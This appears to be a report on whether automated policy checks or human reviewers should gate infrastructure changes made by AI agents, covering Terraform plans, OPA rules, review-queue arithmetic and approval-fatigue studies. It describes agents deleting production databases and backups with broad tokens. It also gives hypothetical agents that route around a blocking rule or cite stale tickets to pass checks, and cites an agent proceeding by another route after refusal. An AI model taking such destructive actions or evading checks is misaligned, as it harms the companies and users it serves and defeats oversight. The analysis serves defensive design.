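# Automated policy enforcement versus human review for infrastructure changes made by AI agents

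## How AI agents change production systems, and who checks the changes

Automated policy enforcement means that a program decides whether a change to a computer system may go ahead, using rules that people wrote beforehand. Human review is the older method, in which a person approves or rejects a change before it takes effect. Companies have long used both. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as cloud commands. The balance between automated enforcement and human review is now in dispute because agents make changes that engineers used to make, and can make them faster than anyone can read them.

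This report covers changes to infrastructure, meaning the servers, networks, databases and permissions that an application runs on. Most companies rent at least some of their infrastructure from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Many keep a staging copy for testing, separate from production, the running systems that users depend on. An agent that deletes a production database can stop a company from taking orders, while deleting a staging database wastes a few hours of someone's time.

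### Files, plans and the apply step

Engineers can set up a server by clicking through a cloud provider's web portal. With infrastructure as code, they instead write text files that describe the servers, networks and databases a company wants, and a tool builds them from the files. HashiCorp's Terraform leads the market for such tools (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, 2025).

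Terraform works in two steps. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the plan step reads the current state of existing infrastructure, compares it with the configuration files, and lists the actions that would make the two match, without changing anything. The apply step carries out those actions.

By default, `terraform apply` creates a new plan and waits for someone to approve it. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* documents two ways to skip the approval prompt. One is the "-auto-approve" option. The other is to pass Terraform a previously saved plan file, which it applies without a prompt because it treats passing the file as approval. HashiCorp intends saved plans mainly for automated pipelines, so any human approval in such a pipeline has to happen before the file reaches the apply step.

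Terraform also records what it has built in a state file. If someone changes the running system without using Terraform, the files no longer describe it correctly, and engineers call the difference drift.

### One change, followed through

Suppose an engineer tells an agent to cut storage costs. The agent reads the infrastructure files, finds that a database of customer records has 500 gigabytes of storage and uses only a fraction of it, and edits the number to 200. It submits the edit as a pull request, a proposal to merge the new text into the company's shared files. A pipeline then runs the plan step and attaches the result:

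```
# cloud_database.customers must be replaced
-/+ resource "cloud_database" "customers" {
      ~ storage_gb = 500 -> 200   # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The wording follows real Terraform output, such as a plan that the user Ruman1996 posted on HashiCorp's forum. The mark "-/+" means that Terraform will destroy a resource and then create a replacement. If someone approves the plan, the pipeline runs apply, which destroys the old database, and the application connects to a new one that has the right name and size but no customer data.

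Nothing in the plan refers to customer records. A reader has to know that destroying a database also deletes its data, and has to notice one comment at the end of one line. The edit in the pull request is even less informative, since it is a single number.

The case is invented, but each part of it has a counterpart in providers' documentation. Microsoft's managed MySQL database service does not support reducing a server's storage, so anyone who wants less storage needs a new server. HashiCorp's *ForceNew* explains that the people who write Terraform's connections to each cloud can mark a setting so that any change to it destroys the existing resource and creates a new one. On AWS, changing a database's port, the number through which programs connect to it, makes Amazon's own infrastructure tool, CloudFormation, build a new database and delete the old one, according to AWS's *Understand update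 behaviors of stack resources*. The data is lost too, unless someone has taken a snapshot (a copy of the database at one moment) and restores it. AWS's *class CfnDBInstance (construct)* states that when CloudFormation replaces a database, it also deletes the snapshots that AWS took automatically and keeps only those that somebody made by hand.

Suppose the database edit is one of 600 changes that agents propose that day, nearly all of them harmless. One reviewer working eight hours without a break would have 48 seconds for each. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 100 hours, which would fill the working day of more than twelve people. With so many changes, a plan is also more likely to be out of date by the time it is applied. HashiCorp warns that other changes made in the meantime can alter what an earlier plan would do, and advises checking the final plan again before applying it.

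### When an agent goes round the files

An agent can change a cloud system without editing any files. Yang and colleagues describe four ways that engineers, and now agents, manage a cloud: programming libraries, typed commands, infrastructure as code and the web portal. All four use the provider's API, the interface through which programs send instructions to the provider. An agent with a valid credential can call the API directly, in which case there is no edited file, pull request or plan for a colleague to read.

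The routes also differ in where a deletion becomes visible. In their 2025 experiments, Yang and colleagues asked agents to switch a virtual machine from a standard type to a cheaper interruptible one, which meant deleting the machine and building another. The agents that used libraries, commands or the portal had to delete the machine as a separate step. The agent that used Terraform only had to change one attribute, and Terraform handled the replacement. Typed commands therefore make the deletion explicit but give no preview of it, while an infrastructure-as-code edit looks trivial and the deletion shows up in the plan.

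PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database on 24 April 2026 when an AI agent deleted it directly. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reported that the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been working on a routine task in the staging environment. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* relayed founder Jeremy Crane's account that a single API call deleted the database and its backups, causing a 30-hour outage.

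The hosting company, Railway, published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In it, Abdelwahab wrote that the agent had found an access token, in effect a password for programs, on the user's machine. The token covered everything in the customer's account. Railway's web dashboard already delayed such deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, and it could also batch changes for someone to review before they took effect. The post promotes Railway's safety features, but it concedes that the same deletion through the API happened immediately, with no way for users to undo it. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. The two accounts differ on the backups. Abdelwahab wrote that the API call only made them look unavailable, and the company did recover the data.

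Using Terraform does not by itself ensure that a person reviews each change either. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev, who runs online data engineering courses and writes as alexeyondata, describes letting the agent Claude Code run plan and apply for a new website in February 2026. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create it all again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it. While the agent was removing the duplicates, he copied over an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it, which put in place an older state file describing the live course platform, and then ran Terraform's destroy command. This deleted the database, network, load balancers and automatic snapshots. AWS support found a copy of the database that Grigorev could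 not see and restored it about 24 hours later.

Grigorev saw the agent announce the destroy command and let it continue because deleting Terraform's resources through Terraform sounded sensible. He did not check a list of what the command would remove, which would have included the course platform. He now reads every plan and runs every command himself.

### The two usual forms of human review

The more common form is a colleague's approval. The author of a change opens a pull request, another engineer reads the edit and, on careful teams, the plan, and the pipeline stops until that engineer approves. Approval can take minutes or days. It also provides separation of duties, the requirement that someone other than the author approve each change. Agents make this separation a little less clear, because an engineer who approves work they told an agent to do may not count as an independent reviewer.

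Larger organisations, and those with auditors to satisfy, may add a change advisory board. People from operations, security and the business side meet on a schedule, often weekly, to consider written descriptions of what each proposed change will do, when it will happen, what could go wrong and how to reverse it. A board can spot a clash that a single code reviewer would miss, such as a database move planned for the night of the payroll run. But it is much slower than code review, and no board can discuss 600 changes a day. Many organisations therefore give routine kinds of change standing approval, which means they already use a rule in place of a reviewer for those changes.

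Machine speed, by contrast, describes a check that makes a decision in milliseconds, without waiting for a person. Agents are often slower, because a language model needs time to produce each step, but they still act faster than a person watching can respond. Crane's nine seconds, for example, would not have been enough time to open a pull request.

### Where a control can act

A control can stop or limit a harmful change at four points, which differ mostly in how much information is available and how much damage the change has already done.

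- **On the plan.** Nothing has changed yet, and the full list of intended actions is there to read. A colleague can read it, and so can a policy engine, a program that compares a change with written rules and returns a decision. A rule against destroying any production database would stop the storage edit here. The weakness is coverage, because a change without a plan never passes this point.
- **On each action.** The control sits between the agent and the provider, or inside the provider, and allows or refuses each call as it arrives. Since every route ends in the API, a check there can cover the PocketOS kind of case as well. But it has one call to go on. A request to delete a database looks the same whether it belongs to a sensible clean-up or to a cost saving gone wrong.
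- **During release.** The change goes to a small part of the system first, a practice called canary release, and spreads only if nothing breaks. This limits the blast radius, meaning how many systems or users a faulty change can harm. It suits a fleet of identical servers. A single customer database has no small part to start with, though a company that keeps a separate database for each region could replace one and wait.
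- **Afterwards.** Monitoring raises an alarm and someone, or some program, performs a rollback, returning the system to its state before the change. For the customer database that depends entirely on whether a usable copy survived, and the automatic snapshots may have gone with the original.

People can act at any of these points, though they usually act on the plan. In a forecast for 2026, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body that looks after open-source cloud software, instead groups controls by type, into "golden paths", "guardrails", "safety nets" and manual review. Guardrails block forbidden configurations and apply to the plan or the action. Safety nets cover monitoring, rollback and backups. Golden paths are pre-approved templates that come before all four points and make the safe choice the easy one, so that fewer bad changes are proposed.

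### The dispute

One side holds that approval queues are too slow for agents. Stephen Catanzano, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, argued in TechTarget's *Building governance for machine speed* that slowing AI down to match human oversight "defeats the purpose entirely", and that checks should run as fast as the agents do. The article discloses that Omdia's analysts have business relationships with technology vendors. Nirmata's *Infrastructure Change Is Outpacing Human Governance* says more bluntly that governance with a human in the loop "simply doesn't scale". Nirmata sells tools for Kyverno, a policy engine, and the post ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration. It offers no measurements, but the arithmetic of 600 changes gives its claim some support.

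Supporters of human review argue that written rules cannot capture what an experienced reviewer knows. The CNCF calls manual review crucial for accountability and for risk assessment "that only human judgment can provide", although the rest of its forecast looks forward to near-complete autonomy and it is funded by companies that sell cloud software. Working engineers supply better evidence. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, a Fortune article (Nolan, 2026), quotes David Loker, a vice-president at CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. He described AI-written code that looked perfectly valid but rested on false assumptions about his company's systems and would have taken down its production database. He thought the code might have passed a quick human review. An Amazon engineer who asked not to be named told Nolan that colleagues who rely on AI "stop reviewing the code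 altogether".

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Catanzano would still pause unusual actions for a person to review, Nirmata wants to keep human judgement for design and strategy, and the CNCF would reserve manual review for decisions that are high-risk, complex or financial. They don't explain how to identify those cases among the 600 changes before anyone has looked at them. A rule that forbids deleting production databases would catch the storage edit, but it would also wrongly block an agent from deleting a database that the company had retired the week before. And it would miss an agent shutting off a small, unlabelled server that one engineer remembers is still needed for invoicing.

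## What human review catches and what it costs

Human review relies on knowledge that nobody has written into a rule, such as an engineer's memory that an unlabelled server still handles invoicing. The reviewer compares the edit, the author's description of it and any plan with what they know about what each part of the system is for, who depends on it and what else the company is doing that week. They can approve the change, reject it or send it back with a comment.

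A reviewer who knows the company's plans can stop changes that break no rule. For example, an agent might double the number of servers behind a service that the company will close on Friday. The new servers are of a permitted size and in a permitted region, but they waste money. Or an agent might move a shop's database to new hardware on the evening before the annual sale, when the same move a week later would bother nobody. A company can turn some of this knowledge into rules, such as blocking all changes on payroll night, but only for events that somebody thought of in advance.

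Reviewers can also catch mistakes. *Bugs in Infrastructure as Code* (2018) found that most defects in infrastructure files were assignment errors, meaning wrong configuration values and syntax errors. It recommended automated checkers for syntax and code review for finding the correct values. The storage edit from 500 to 200 assigns a new value with valid syntax, so only someone who knows how the provider handles a smaller disk would object to it.

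How often reviewers object is hard to measure. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) analysed 231,151 infrastructure pull requests on GitHub, by both people and agents. Authors or reviewers closed 38,262 of them, about one in six, without merging them. This is only a rough guide to what review catches, because it includes work that some authors will have abandoned themselves and leaves out faults that a reviewer spotted and the author then fixed.

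Reviewers often lack the knowledge they need. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field study at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, where missing context and frequent task switching were among the main difficulties of ordinary code review. Missing context is probably a bigger problem for infrastructure changes, because much of the context, such as which team uses a server or when the payroll runs, isn't in the files.

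### The arithmetic of a review queue

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each change and reviews for six hours a day can handle 36 changes a day. A company with 600 changes a day needs 17 reviewers. The earlier figure of just over twelve is correct only if reviewers can read plans for eight hours a day without a break.

Seventeen is also too few in practice, because changes do not arrive at neat intervals. The simplest formula for a queue with one reviewer is

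W = 1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of reviews the person can complete in an hour, λ is the number of changes that arrive in an hour, and W is the average time in hours from submission to decision. It assumes that changes arrive at random and that most reviews are short while a few are long. At ten minutes a review, μ is 6. If five changes arrive each hour, W is one hour, made up of ten minutes of review and fifty minutes of waiting. If 5.7 arrive, W rises to 3.3 hours. A 14% increase in work has more than tripled the delay, and at six arrivals an hour the backlog grows without limit.

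If the 17 reviewers split the 600 changes evenly, each receives about 5.9 an hour, and the formula gives an average of 8.5 hours, longer than the six hours they spend reviewing. This is a long-run average, and a queue that starts empty in the morning takes a while to reach it. With 20 reviewers, each receives five an hour and the average falls to one hour. So the company has to pay for some idle time if it wants quick decisions.

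A shared queue would help a great deal. If any free reviewer could take the next change, 17 people would keep the average below 40 minutes. But this works only if every reviewer understands every system. If only one engineer knows the invoicing server, changes to it have to wait for that engineer. Agents may also submit dozens of changes at once, which makes any queue longer than the formula predicts.

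### Do approval boards prevent failures?

The best-known evidence on change advisory boards comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme that surveys people who build and run software. In 2018 its founders published *Accelerate*, a book comparing teams by how they approve changes. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the main result. Teams that needed outside approval took longer to deliver changes, released less often and recovered more slowly from failures. External approval did not correlate with the change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure in production. The book concluded that external approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all".

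According to *Chapter 7*, a reader's notes on the book, teams with peer review or no approval process performed better, while requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance.

DORA (2019) advised organisations to replace heavyweight external approval with peer review. DORA's current guidance still relies on that report, which predates AI agents in production. According to the guidance, DORA found no evidence that a more formal external process is associated with fewer failed changes. The guidance also suggests that external approval might do harm, because when approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release them in larger batches, which are riskier. Peer review can still provide the separation of duties that some regulations require.

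These are correlations. According to the same guidance, organisations often respond to instability by adding heavier approvals, so the teams with boards may have been less stable to begin with. In that case, an ordinary fail rate could mean that their boards were helping, and the surveys cannot rule that out. The finding that boards slow delivery is easier to accept.

A 2021 review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) used financial firms' own records of more than a million production changes made in 2019, with detailed figures from 23 firms. About 1.6% of the changes caused an incident. The rate was 3.8% for the nearly 68,000 changes that firms classed as major, even though these generally received more scrutiny. Review boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and some rejected none all year. The FCA suggested that many boards act more as "flight control" than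 as a check on quality.

Firms send boards their most complicated work, so the higher failure rate for major changes is not evidence against boards. A board that approves 90% of changes may still be useful, because engineers who expect awkward questions may prepare better or drop a weak proposal before the meeting. But a board that rejects nothing in a year can have little effect beyond this influence on engineers and some help with scheduling.

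Firms rush or shorten some approval steps for emergency changes, yet about 1.5% of these changes caused a new incident, slightly less than the average. The FCA noted that this might reflect careful work under pressure, or that staff might have recorded new problems under an incident that was already open. Its data also gave some support to both sides. Firms whose governance arrangements had lasted more than a year had fewer incidents, as did firms that released smaller changes more often. The figures combine infrastructure and application changes, so they don't give a failure rate for infrastructure alone.

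### When AI triples the number of changes

Peer review also depends on reviewers having time to read the changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at an unnamed business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI. By the end of the study, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

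The company handled most of the extra work by having people read less of it. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote at least one review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but roughly doubled their approvals without comment. This pattern is what one would expect if people had only a fixed amount of time for careful review, although an approval without comment does not prove that the reviewer skipped the reading.

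The delays followed the queue formula fairly closely. The slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review had been taking at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delivery times recovered mainly because more changes bypassed this kind of review.

Even so, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The revert rate, which is the share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers also did not seem to spend a larger share of their time on repairs. In the week after they merged an AI-written change, the bug fixes and new features they opened increased about equally.

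Much of the lost human review may have been catching very little, or the AI reviewers may have caught the same faults. Reverts may also be a poor measure of harm, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss outages and long-term maintenance problems. They can make a reasonable causal case that AI raised output, because they compared each developer's work before and after adoption. But their figures on review coverage and reverts are company-wide trends from a period when the tools, the workload and the review process were all changing.

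The findings also come mostly from application code, where reverting a faulty change usually fixes the problem. Restoring the old code for a checkout page, for example, restores the old page. But reverting the storage edit would change the number back to 500 and leave the customer database empty. So a flat revert rate at a software company is weak evidence that an infrastructure team could safely review fewer plans.

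### Why reviewers approve harmful changes

Approval fatigue and automation bias make human review less reliable than it looks. Approval fatigue is the tendency to accept requests with less and less thought after seeing many of them. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output and neglect one's own checks. Grigorev's decision to let Claude Code run the destroy command shows some automation bias.

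Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an AI agent's requests in email, cloud documents and procurement. Each person used one of four screens and judged twelve requests, six of them unsafe. In a typical unsafe request, the agent asked to send a file to an approved recipient after filling it with data the user had told it not to share.

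| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

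Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the final rearrangement is uncertain, since the plausible range after adjustment ran from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The volunteers were unpaid and their tasks did not involve infrastructure, but infrastructure reviewers face a similar difficulty. A person who sees only the new storage figure has even less information than one who sees the plan, and neither the figure nor the plan mentions customer records.

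At 33 seconds each, one person could review 600 changes in five and a half hours, but on these results they would approve about a quarter of the harmful ones. That share could well be higher for infrastructure. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay suspicious, unlike someone who sees one dangerous plan in several hundred.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that fatigue is only part of the problem with human review, so asking people for approval less often would not solve it. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what its user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Twelve of the 34 people in this group let the assistant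 permanently delete an old work timesheet, which was not part of its task.

Another group set standing rules first, and mostly chose to have the assistant ask them. They received about 11 prompts on average, yet approved 67% of the excessive actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel protected, but Yan did not test that explanation. The rules also determined which actions this group saw, so the difference in approval rates may partly reflect differences in the actions themselves. A session of about eleven minutes is also too short to show how people behave after months of prompts.

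Technically skilled reviewers can still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced silent defects, meaning faults with no visible error. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of a defect and misread it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked an agent's work using a long display of its steps missed small errors that had large effects.

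AI-written reviews can also misdirect a human reviewer. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers read such reviews alongside the code. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and judged that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had switched on a mode that approves everything. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so the user could hardly make an informed decision. The collection contains only failures, so it cannot show how often approval prompts prevent damage.

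Anthropic introduced an automatic mode in Claude Code partly to reduce approval fatigue, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests. According to the study, repeated approval shouldn't be treated as a sign of trust, because it may come from habit or pressure to keep moving. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route.

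### Amazon adds reviewers

Amazon responded to an outage involving one of its AI tools by requiring more human review, though it disputes much of what the press reported. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times account, which says that in mid-December 2025 AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees also described a second outage involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention".

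The newspaper reported that AWS gave the tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them. In both cases the engineers could make the changes without a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

Amazon blamed the December interruption on misconfigured access controls and denied that AI was the cause. It wrote that the event had affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon had earlier told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Its new safeguards included "mandatory peer review for production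 access".

The two accounts of the December incident are closer than they sound. Kiro may have made a poor choice, and its role allowed it to carry that choice out. A role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the deletion whatever Kiro decided, and whether or not anyone was watching. A second engineer might also have stopped it, but this case doesn't show how likely that was, because no second engineer was required to review the change. Kiro's request for authorisation doesn't replace a second reviewer, since it goes to the person already running the agent. Amazon's wording leaves it unclear whether colleagues now review each change or only each grant of access.

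The second dispute concerned Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of four high-severity incidents in one week. One disruption lasted six hours, according to Tom's Hardware, and kept customers from viewing product details or completing purchases. Amazon attributed it to a faulty code deployment. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff by email that the site's availability had "not been good recently". A briefing described incidents with a "high blast radius" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes".

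The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, again citing the Financial Times, reported in March 2026 that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted code changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, so it is still disputed whether the rule ever took effect. The company wrote that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and none had involved AI-written code. Roytburg's article, as republished by JBizNews, adds that an early version of the document for the meeting named AI-assisted changes as a factor. According to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions, someone removed the reference before the meeting.

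In Amazon's account of the one incident that involved AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The advice had therefore already passed through a person, who believed it. Sign-off by a senior engineer would have helped only if the senior engineer knew the wiki was wrong. Amazon added that its systems had allowed the mistake to spread further than it should have. Tighter limits on each change could reduce that spread without adding human review.

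A sign-off rule would also put extra work on the people with the least time to spare. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* pointed out that, according to the Financial Times, Amazon had cut more than 30,000 jobs since October 2025. If five junior engineers each submit one AI-assisted change an hour, and each change takes ten minutes to check, their senior colleague spends fifty minutes of every hour reviewing, and the average change still takes an hour to clear review.

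## Checking a planned change against written rules

A written rule can stop a dangerous plan without using a reviewer's time, as long as someone foresaw the danger. With policy as code, engineers write such rules in a form that a policy engine can apply to every plan. Open-source projects most often use Open Policy Agent (OPA), a free general-purpose engine with its own rule language, Rego.

### From plan to decision

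The check runs between Terraform's plan and apply steps. The Open Policy Agent (OPA) tutorial *Terraform* describes the sequence. The pipeline saves the plan to a file, converts it to JSON, a text format that programs can read easily, and passes it with the rules to OPA, which returns a decision. The tutorial leaves the next step to each company, but normally the pipeline applies the saved plan if it passes and stops if it does not.

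HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* describes what the file contains. A list called `resource_changes` has an entry for each resource, with the actions Terraform intends to take and the resource's settings before and after. For the storage edit from 500 to 200 gigabytes, and assuming that the company labels its databases, a shortened entry would look like this:

```json
{
  "address": "cloud_database.customers",
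  "type": "cloud_database",
  "change": {
    "actions": ["delete", "create"],
    "before": { "storage_gb": 500, "tags": { "env": "production" } },
    "after":  { "storage_gb": 200, "tags": { "env": "production" } }
  },
  "action_reason": "replace_because_cannot_update"
}
```

The deletion is a separate word here, so it is harder to miss than in the version people read. HashiCorp writes a replacement as two actions so that a program can search for "delete" and find every case where Terraform will remove something. The `action_reason` line is less dependable because HashiCorp treats its values as display hints and may add new ones.

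A rule against deleting production databases takes a few lines of Rego:

```rego
package terraform.guard

deny contains msg if {
    some r in input.resource_changes
    r.type == "cloud_database"
    r.change.before.tags.env == "production"
    "delete" in r.change.actions
    msg := sprintf("%s: plan deletes a production database", [r.address])
}
```

OPA goes through the plan looking for an entry that is a database, has a production label and includes a deletion. All three conditions must hold. For each match, OPA adds a message to the `deny` list, and for the storage edit it returns:

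```json
{
  "result": [{
    "path": "tfplan.json",
    "result": ["cloud_database.customers: plan deletes a production database"]
  }]
}
```

OPA only reports its decision. The pipeline must enforce it, which requires a signal that the pipeline treats as a failure. A code example, *Sample terraform with a resource that we'd like to catch*, uses the option `--fail-defined`, which makes OPA exit with an error code when a rule finds a violation. If an engineer forgets the option and the pipeline doesn't check the result another way, the pipeline can delete the database even after OPA prints the message above.

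Suppose the pipeline does stop, and the agent reads the message and tries again. It leaves the old database alone, adds a new 200-gigabyte one called `customers_small`, and changes the application's settings to use it. Terraform now plans one addition, one update and no deletions, so the rule returns an empty list and the pipeline applies the plan. The application connects to an empty database, so customers cannot log in and any new orders go into the wrong place. This is better than the original plan because the old records survive, but the shop is still down and someone will have to merge two sets of orders. A second rule could forbid pointing an application at a new database, but it would also block every legitimate migration.

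The Open Policy Agent tutorial scores changes with points instead of banning them outright. Deleting a server adds 10 points to a plan's score, and creating one adds 1. Deleting an auto-scaling group, which adds and removes servers as demand changes, adds 100 points, and creating one adds 10. A plan passes if it scores less than 30 and does not change permissions. A plan that creates one group and one server scores 11 and passes, while one that creates three groups and a server would score 31 and fail. The tutorial suggests that companies could use such scores to approve routine changes automatically and reduce their reviewers' work.

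However, the points table lists only servers and groups, so deleting a customer database adds no points and the plan passes. The permissions rule also misses changes, because it matches only the exact resource type `aws_iam`, while Terraform's types for AWS permissions have longer names, such as `aws_iam_role`. The code is a simplified teaching example, but a company that copied it would run the check on every plan and still miss some of the most serious mistakes. The tutorial also suggests that rules take into account who proposed the plan, which is more useful here because a company could give agents a lower limit than engineers.

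### Admission checks in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across a group of machines called a cluster, has a comparable check. Every request to change the cluster goes through its API server. According to DevOpsCube, a site for infrastructure engineers, the server first checks who is making the request and then whether they have permission. A third stage, admission control, examines what the request would do. Requests that only read data skip this stage.

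The admission check can run in an outside program, such as the policy engine Kyverno. DevOpsCube's *How to Implement Native Admission Policies in Kubernetes* explains that the server sends this program a description of the request and waits for a reply that allows or rejects it.

Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* describes a built-in alternative. Its sample rule, `object.spec.replicas <= 5`, limits how many copies of an application may run. If someone requests six, Kubernetes refuses and quotes the failed expression. Administrators can instead have Kubernetes warn the sender or record the violation in the audit log. If the rule contains an error, Kubernetes rejects the request by default.

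The sample applies only to requests that create or update something, so an administrator who adapts it to protect a database running inside the cluster has to add `DELETE` to the list of operations. A deletion request has no new object to examine, so the rule must also read the production label from `oldObject`, the version that already exists.

Unlike a plan check, an admission check covers commands that an agent runs directly, but it evaluates only one request at a time. It applies only to resources the cluster manages. A cloud provider's service manages the customer database in the running example, so a call to delete it never reaches the cluster and needs a separate check.

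### What a plan leaves out

Terraform cannot determine some settings until it has built the resource. In a thread on HashiCorp's forum, *JSON plan output data missing?*, a user describes a plan that listed nine settings of a disk, including encryption, as "known after apply". The JSON version replaced all nine with a single `true` in a section for unknown values. HashiCorp warns that in the JSON's summary of planned values, an unknown setting looks the same as one that nobody set.

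Rego treats a comparison with a missing value as undefined, so a rule that rejects disks with `encrypted == false` does not fire when the plan lacks that value, and the disk gets through. A rule that requires `encrypted == true` would block the disk, even if the provider encrypts every disk automatically. The rule's author has to accept a possible miss or a likely false alarm, or check the disk again after the apply step. The deletion rule avoids this problem because the plan already contains the database's existing label and the intended actions.

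A plan can also become dangerous after it passes the check. Suppose that at noon OPA approves a plan to delete a staging database. At 12:20 an engineer connects the live invoicing service to that database, and at 12:30 the pipeline applies the plan. Neither the plan nor the rule has changed, but the deletion now stops invoicing. Applying the saved plan rather than making a new one ensures that Terraform takes only the actions OPA checked, but those actions may no longer be safe, so the gap between check and apply should be short.

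Some changes also need more than one round of planning and applying. Terraform marks a plan as incomplete if further work is expected afterwards, and HashiCorp recommends that automated pipelines either start the next round or prompt someone to do so. Each round produces a new plan, which needs its own check.

If nobody labelled the customer database, the deletion rule allows it to be deleted. The author could reverse the rule so that OPA blocks the deletion of any database without a staging label, but this would also block the removal of every unlabelled test database. Neither version can check whether a label is correct. Both would pass a plan in which an agent tidying up labels changes `production` to `staging`, and then a plan a week later in which another agent deletes the database.

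Rules about procedure have the same weakness. A company can require a ticket number for every deletion and an owner's name for every server. An agent whose change is refused can then supply both, perhaps by citing an old ticket and naming the first team it finds. A better rule would check that the ticket exists and is still open. But it could not check whether the ticket justifies deleting the database, because the plan does not record the reason for the deletion.

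### Drift and its repair

Changes that bypass Terraform, like the deletion at PocketOS, escape a plan check. They can also cause drift, where the files no longer match the running infrastructure, if nobody copies the changes back into the files. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) reports, from interviews with a major cloud provider, that engineers bypass their files to fix an outage quickly, to try out settings while tuning performance, or to turn on extra logging while they look for a fault.

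Terraform treats the files as correct, so it will try to reverse the change. For example, an engineer might use the web portal to raise a service from 4 servers to 10 during a busy night. The next plan, made only to correct a label, would also reduce the service from 10 servers to 4. The deletion rule would allow this update. Terraform does list the update in the plan, but it cannot detect new resources created by another route, because it has no record of them.

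Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, built an AI agent called NSync that edits Terraform files to match the running system. It starts from the provider's log of API calls, which records changes however they were made. NSync discards calls that only read data, ignores resources that somebody created and then deleted, and uses a language model to work out what changed. It then edits the files and compares them with the running system, using read-only tools because testing a repair on a live system could break it.

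The researchers tested NSync on 372 cases of drift in five real Terraform projects. It produced a correct repair within three attempts in 97% of cases, compared with 71% for a standard Claude agent. On a single attempt, the figures were 80% and 49%. The single-attempt figures are a better guide to practice because the researchers could check repairs against an answer key, while a company would not know which of three repairs was right. About one in five of NSync's repairs would therefore be wrong, and someone would have to catch the error.

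NSync also treats every outside change as one to keep. Yang and colleagues leave separating wanted from unwanted changes to future work. If an agent had opened a database to the whole internet, NSync would write that into the files as if the company had intended it. Plan-time rules might also miss the problem. In the researchers' tests, a repair counted as correct if Terraform had nothing left to do except start managing resources it had not managed before, so a rule that checks only for dangerous actions would find none. To catch the open database, a rule would have to check the database's settings, whether or not the plan changes them.

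### What existing rules cover

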